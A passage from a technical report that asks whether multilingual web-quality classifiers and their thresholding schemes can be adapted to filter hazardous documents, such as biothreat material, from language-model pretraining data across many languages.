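These guard models judge short texts, and most of the harm in a prompt is in the request. A research paper usually contains no request, and its danger lies in details that may take up one paragraph out of a hundred. Aegis labels therefore cannot be used to train a hazard classifier, even in English. The method can still be reused, by translating labelled documents into a dozen or so languages and fine-tuning a multilingual encoder on all of them.

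Long texts cause problems that tests on prompts don't reveal. Bansal and Mishra removed every text longer than XLM-R's limit of 512 tokens from both training and test data. This removed 3% or less of the data in most languages, and more in languages whose words split into many tokens. The same rule would exclude almost all research papers. IndicGuard accepts 2,048 tokens, including its instructions and a list of 23 safety categories.

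*AprielGuard* trains a model with 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, but running a model that size over a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. To compare it with a smaller classifier limited to 512 tokens, *AprielGuard* cuts long inputs into overlapping chunks and uses the highest score. Overlap makes it less likely that a cut splits the hazardous passage, but it adds chunks, and each extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. An 8,000-token paper gives 21 chunks with 512-token windows that overlap by 128, compared with 16 without overlap.

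Chunks also need their own labels in training. If a developer cuts a hazardous paper into 21 chunks and labels them all hazardous, the introduction and reference list are mislabeled even before translation. Translation then adds errors that depend on length. Bramhecha and colleagues split long texts at sentence boundaries to fit Google Translate's limits, then rejoined the pieces. This works for conversations, but if the translator skips a paper's methods section, the harmless remainder keeps its hazardous label. Checking the label of the whole back-translated document might not catch this if the abstract alone triggers the English classifier.

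## English quality filters extended to a hundred languages

Language model developers run classifiers over whole web corpora to pick the best training text, and some have extended English classifiers to languages that have no labels of their own. These quality filters are the closest existing systems to a multilingual hazard filter. They score web pages of every length and subject, usually with a small head on a frozen multilingual encoder. The main difference is that a quality filter keeps roughly the top tenth of each language's documents, while a hazard filter has to find a few dangerous documents among thousands.

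### Labelling the original text with scores for its translation

Many guard model developers translate labelled English text into other languages. Sabolčec and colleagues translated in the opposite direction:

1. They drew a random 0.1% of the web pages in the hundred largest languages of FineWeb2 and had Qwen3-32B translate them into English. Their prompt asks for the style, formatting and even the typos of the original, with no sentence skipped.
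2. They ran existing English quality classifiers on the translations. One, FineWeb-Edu, rates educational value from 0 to 5. The other, DCLM, estimates the probability that a text resembles instructions and explanations more than ordinary web text.
3. They went back to the original pages and computed a vector for each with XLM-R or mmBERT, leaving the encoder unchanged.
4. They trained a small network to predict the English classifier's score from the vector of the original page. The training set had about 5 million pages in other languages and a million in English.

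The finished classifier takes Thai or Hindi text directly, so nobody has to translate the other 99.9% of the corpus.

The team gives two reasons for translating into English. The training pages keep the variety of the multilingual web, whereas English pages translated into other languages would all have English subjects and habits. Their translators also did better in this direction. A third benefit for hazards would be that the network learns from a German page that says *Milzbrand*, with a label based on an English translation that says *anthrax*.

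In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate scored English texts into 17 languages and trained a classifier on the translations. They also tried translating into English, but did not use that approach for their main method. All 17 languages have plenty of web text, which probably makes the direction of translation matter less.

A third option is to train on original text in each language instead of translations. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) gave three large language models English instructions to rate up to 500,000 original web pages in each of 35 European languages. They then trained small heads on those ratings. Agreement with human ratings was good in most languages but clearly lower in Irish, Maltese and Basque, which probably had little text in the encoder's training data. The human ratings came from 511 English pages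 translated into every language, so this test has the same weakness as most guard model tests.

### What would change with hazard labels

The first step would become riskier. If a translator refuses or tones down a hazardous page, the English classifier gives the result a low score, and the network learns that such pages are harmless. In translate-test, a bad translation affects only one document, but here it can cause the filter to miss similar documents across the whole corpus.

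A random sample would also contain few hazardous pages. If one page in a thousand is hazardous, a sample of 5 million would include about 5,000, most of them in large languages like Russian and German. It would probably include no hazardous pages in Amharic, so the filter would depend entirely on transfer from other languages to recognize them.

For DCLM, Sabolčec and colleagues train the network on z = ln(p / (1 − p)) instead of the probability p. A hazard filter with a very low threshold would benefit from this choice, because z spreads small probabilities further apart. For example, the biothreat filter's threshold is a probability of 0.0105. This is almost equal to a probability of 0.001, but the corresponding z-scores are −4.5 and −6.9.

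The network minimises the absolute difference between its prediction and the target, which works poorly for a rare class. If the encoder gives a group of documents nearly the same vectors, the network predicts their median target. Suppose this happens with dangerous and ordinary virology papers in Thai, and that 30% of them are dangerous with a target of 4, while the rest have a target of −6. The median is −6, so the filter would miss every dangerous paper at a threshold of −4.5. If the network minimised squared differences instead, it would predict the mean, −3, and the filter would flag every paper, including the ordinary ones. Ali and colleagues dealt with a milder form of the problem by training one set of heads on a sample with scores spread as evenly as they could manage, which meant heavily oversampling the rare top-rated pages.

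### How far English alone goes

Sabolčec and colleagues tested their filters by keeping the top-scoring 10% of each language's text, training new language models on it and measuring the models' accuracy on general benchmarks. They varied how many languages the quality classifier was trained on. The table shows results, in percent, for the FineWeb-Edu version with mmBERT. The 1-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on English and 20 other languages. The 8-billion-parameter model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and then trained on another 63 billion filtered tokens. CulturalBench, in the last column, consists of questions about everyday customs in different countries.

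| Training languages of the quality classifier | 1B model, average of nine benchmarks | 8B model, CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.5 | – |
| English only | 40.8 | 59.3 |
| English and 5 others | 41.2 | – |
| English and 10 others | 40.8 | – |
| English and 20 others | 41.4 | – |
| English and 100 others | 41.4 | 61.6 |

At the smaller size, the English-only classifier achieved almost four fifths of the full classifier's gain. The 0.6-point gap is hard to distinguish from noise, since adding languages sometimes lowered the score. In similar experiments with models of the same size, Turki and colleagues found that changing only the random sample used to build a classifier moved average accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 in French.

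The 8B result suggests that the English-only filter reduces the benefit of the extra training. The model scored 57.6 on CulturalBench before that training, which raised its score by 1.7 points with the English-only filter and 4.0 with the full filter. Country-level scores are too noisy to show where the difference comes from. They are consistent with only 25 (Brazil) to 59 (China) questions per country, and the English-only version did slightly better than the full one on the questions about Japan. The filtered text was also under 1% of the 8B model's training data, so the test can detect only large differences between filters.

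An English-only classifier may score pages about local subjects too low because it was never trained to value them. This should matter less for virology. The 1B result is more relevant to a hazard filter, and it is encouraging for English and the 20 largest other languages. But mmBERT covers all of these well, so the result is only weak evidence about smaller languages.

### Languages outside the training set

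Good benchmarks are scarce for smaller languages, so Sabolčec and colleagues tested the classifier's scores directly. They had a language model write encyclopedia articles in eight languages, including Kazakh, Assamese and Basque. A working classifier should score these articles above ordinary web pages. It did so even in languages it was not trained on, though all scores in those languages were lower. Adding training languages improved the results. Basque, which has no known relatives, followed the same pattern.

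As with language A in the earlier invented example, the scores drop but the ranking holds. But the test is easy, because an encyclopedia article differs from a random web page in subject, tone and layout. The French article that the team prints as an example has neat section headings, which many web pages lack. The harmfulness probes were tested on similarly easy negatives, and transfer looked nearly perfect until Balani and Panda replaced them with harder ones.

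The team doubted that any available model could write good articles in languages beyond the hundred largest. For those languages, they instead had three language models, Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5, rate web pages for educational value and compared the ratings with the classifier's scores. The ratings and scores correlated positively in every language they checked, except Asháninka (spoken in Peru) when gpt-oss-120b did the rating and Hote (spoken in Papua New Guinea) when Gemma did.

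Agreement with a language model is weaker evidence of a classifier's quality in Asháninka than in French. A model with almost no competence in Asháninka can still rate a page by its layout, numbers and Spanish loanwords, and a classifier on mmBERT vectors might do the same. The two would then agree without using the text's meaning. Those cues may be good enough for rating educational value, but a hazard filter that relied on them would have little chance of separating a laboratory protocol from a school biology lesson.

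### A Nordic classifier on French text

Turki and colleagues trained a quality classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, but no French, and used it to filter French web pages. They then trained 1B language models on the best tenth of the pages, as ranked by this classifier and by two others. A rank correlation of 1 means that a classifier orders the pages exactly as the French-trained one does. The average rank compares the four models over eight benchmarks, and lower is better.

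| Classifier that filtered the French pages | Rank correlation with the French-trained classifier | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.5 | 3.50 |
| Trained on French | 1 | 40.9 | 2.12 |
| Trained on five other Romance languages | 0.71 | 40.6 | 2.12 |
| Trained on four Nordic languages | 0.88 | 41.5 | 2.25 |

The Nordic classifier had the highest average accuracy, but its lead over the French one is smaller than the 0.8-point difference that a different random sample can produce, and its average rank is slightly worse than the French one's. The safest conclusion is that all three filters worked about equally well and better than no filtering.

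Turki and colleagues suggest that the classifier trained on other Romance languages agreed less with the French classifier's rankings of French pages because it had learned Spanish and Italian sentence patterns that don't quite fit French. But it also learned from a larger and more varied set of good examples than the French and Nordic classifiers did, which may be a simpler explanation.

The Nordic classifier gave nine in ten French pages a score under 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most web pages should score near zero on a classifier like this, so the figure alone doesn't measure how far the scores shifted. But a threshold of 0.5 would have kept fewer than one French page in ten, and probably far fewer. Keeping the highest-scoring tenth, whatever their scores, avoided this problem.

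The team writes that it cannot determine why the transfer works. The classifier's good examples were exam questions, chatbot conversations and text from Wikipedia, and its bad examples were random web pages. It might recognise clear and informative writing, or it might recognise the layout of a Wikipedia article or a question with its answer, which looks much the same in Danish and French. The distinction hardly matters for choosing good training text, because the layout is a useful sign of quality.

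Most known hazardous documents are scientific papers, which have abstracts, methods sections and citations in every language, so a classifier could learn to recognise papers instead of hazardous content. It would then transfer almost perfectly to French papers but miss a French forum post with the same content. In English, O'Brien and colleagues reduced this risk by rewriting papers and by using ordinary biology papers as harmless examples, so that layout alone could not separate hazardous documents from harmless ones. A multilingual version would need both measures.

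Turki and colleagues also tried harder negative examples. They scored the web pages with a first classifier, then trained a second one to reject pages taken from between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which are mostly fluent but not very informative. Across French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, this raised the average accuracy of the trained language models from 40.5 to 40.8.

The trick needs no labels, which makes it attractive for small languages, but a hazard filter could not use it directly. A hazard filter's hard negatives are ordinary microbiology papers, which would get hazard scores near the top, among the documents the filter should catch. Treating that score range as harmless would teach the classifier to pass some dangerous papers.

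### The Apertus filters

The toxicity filter of the open Swiss model Apertus uses a separate classifier for each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese) instead of relying on transfer between languages. Each classifier has its own labelled examples, which cover bias about race, gender, religion and disability as well as violence and abuse. The developers removed the 5% of web pages with the highest toxicity scores in each language.

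Because toxic examples were scarce, the developers trained each classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. This makes its scores too high for real web pages. If 1% of pages are toxic, the correct log-odds z is lower by ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6, so a page that scores 0.5 has only about a 1% chance of being toxic. By removing a fixed share of pages, the developers avoided working out this correction in nine languages.

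Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,800 languages, most of which had no toxicity filter. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* notes that the data for low-resource languages was used as is. The developers also exempted some English data from the filter, namely code, mathematics and web pages that a classifier had already selected for educational value, because they considered this selection sufficient filtering. Educational pages made up over half of the tokens they prepared for the first stage of training.

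The exemption is reasonable for toxicity, because few abusive rants would be rated educational. For hazards it would be a serious mistake, because a quality filter may select for hazardous documents. Suppose that one page in a thousand is hazardous and that 60% of the hazardous pages rank in the top tenth for quality. If the filter keeps only that top tenth, six in a thousand of the remaining pages are hazardous. The effect depends on the quality classifier. FineWeb-Edu rates suitability for school pupils, which should lower the score of an advanced protocol, while a classifier trained on professional exam questions might rank the same protocol highly.

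*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, which continues the training of the first version. The first version had a separate quality classifier for each of 20 languages. Apertus 1.5 uses the single classifier that Turki and colleagues developed with hard negatives, and keeps the top 10% of pages in each of the hundred largest languages and a 10% sample of the remaining languages. It reuses the first version's toxicity filters, apparently without extending them to more languages. The list of checks on the training text also covers personal information and website owners' opt-outs, but has no filter for weapons knowledge.

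Quality filters probably spread to other languages faster than hazard classifiers because examples of good text are easier to find. Exam questions and encyclopedia articles exist in many languages, while labelled examples of harm are rare.

### The same share in every language

All these filters set their thresholds as a share of each language's documents. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) used this rule for the 20 separate classifiers behind the first Apertus, and the later quality filters kept it. The reason is that a developer looking for the best pages needs only their order. Ali and colleagues therefore judge classifiers by rank correlation, which ignores any general rise or fall in scores.

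Removing a fixed share of pages in each language is therefore unaffected by score shift, but it hides the most visible sign that the filter is failing. With a threshold set on English, a language where the filter flagged almost nothing would stand out. With a fixed share, the filter removes 5% of Thai pages whether it ranks them perfectly or at random.

Hazardous documents are also much rarer than the pages these shares suit. If 0.1% of a million pages are hazardous and the filter removes 5%, it removes 50,000 pages, of which at most 1,000 can be hazardous. Precision is at most 2%. More generally, if a share π of the documents is hazardous and the filter removes a share q, then

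precision ≤ π / q and recall ≤ q / π

where neither can exceed 100%. A small q limits recall and a large q limits precision, so a single q suits all languages only if hazardous documents are about equally common in all of them.

| Hazardous share of the language's documents | Best precision if the filter removes 5% | Best recall if the filter removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 100% |
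| 0.5% | 10% | 20% |

Nobody has measured these shares. In quality filtering, the best share to keep differs between languages. Turki and colleagues found that keeping 15% of French pages instead of 10% raised average accuracy from 40.6 to 42.1, while in Arabic 56% worked better than 10% or 20%. They compared shares by training models and testing them on ordinary benchmarks, but tuning the share for hazards would take labelled hazardous documents in each language.

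How much low precision matters depends on which pages the filter removes. A hazard classifier gives its highest scores to biology and medicine. If those subjects make up 2% of a language's pages, a filter that removes the highest-scoring 5% would probably remove nearly all of those pages, including advice on vaccines and childbirth.

### Measuring the shift with translated pairs

The method of Sabolčec and colleagues produces millions of pages paired with English translations, which developers could use to replace the fixed share with one threshold for every language. For each language, they would average the difference between the multilingual classifier's z-score on each original page and the English classifier's z-score on its translation. That average estimates the language's score shift, which they would subtract from the multilingual classifier's scores. If the differences have a standard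 deviation of 1, the sample's 280 Amharic pages would give the average with a standard error of about 0.06.

This correction works for language A but would make results worse for language B. Nearly all the pages are harmless, so the developer would measure the 1.5-point rise in harmless scores and subtract it from every page's score. Recall would then drop to 16%, as it did with a fixed share.

Pages with a wide range of English scores would show the difference, because the gap between high and low scores remains in language A and shrinks in language B. If Amharic medical pages score well above Amharic football pages when translated into English, but the scores are close together in the original Amharic, the classifier separates the two less well in Amharic and no threshold will fix it. This test needs no hazard labels, but it depends on good translations and would not show whether the classifier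 can tell dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

Chen, Guo and colleagues try to prevent the shift during training. They include 75,000 pairs in which the same text appears in two languages, and add a penalty when the two scores differ. For a difference d it is

penalty = −ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The penalty is smallest, at 1.39, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.90 when they are 1.5 apart. Hazard filters could adopt this at little cost, since the pairs don't have to be hazardous. But the penalty equalises the scores of translations, and pages by native writers may still score differently. The team also kept the top 10% of text in each language, so their results don't show whether a single threshold would now work for all 17.

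### Benchmark scores and rare documents

Most of the evidence for these filters comes from the benchmark scores of language models trained on the filtered text. This is the right test for a quality filter, and even a filter that makes many errors can do well on it. If a filter misses 30% of the best pages, slightly worse pages take their place and the model learns nearly as much.

The same scores would be almost useless for measuring a hazard filter's recall. If 0.1% of Hindi pages are hazardous and recall falls from 95% to 50%, the hazardous share of the remaining text rises tenfold, from about 0.005% to 0.05%. But over 99.9% of the text is unchanged, so a model's scores on reading comprehension or school science would hardly move. At best, such benchmarks indicate whether a filter has removed too much.

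Sabolčec and colleagues suggest toxicity as a possible next use of their method, and Ali and colleagues mention adult content. Both are more common on the web than weapons knowledge and easier to label, so they would be sensible to try before hazards. Extra filters would also need little compute, because Ali and colleagues' heads hold under 1% of the system's weights and several can share one set of vectors. At their reported speed of about 11,000 pages a minute on one A100 chip, scoring the roughly 5 billion pages in FineWeb2's hundred largest languages would take about 7,600 GPU-hours, around 1% of the estimate for translating them.

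Messmer and colleagues have published the XLM-R vectors of their web pages in 20 languages, so a developer working in those languages could start without computing them. Each vector is an average over only the first 512 tokens of a page. A hazardous passage of 50 tokens would contribute about a tenth of the vector, and one that came after the first 512 tokens would contribute nothing.
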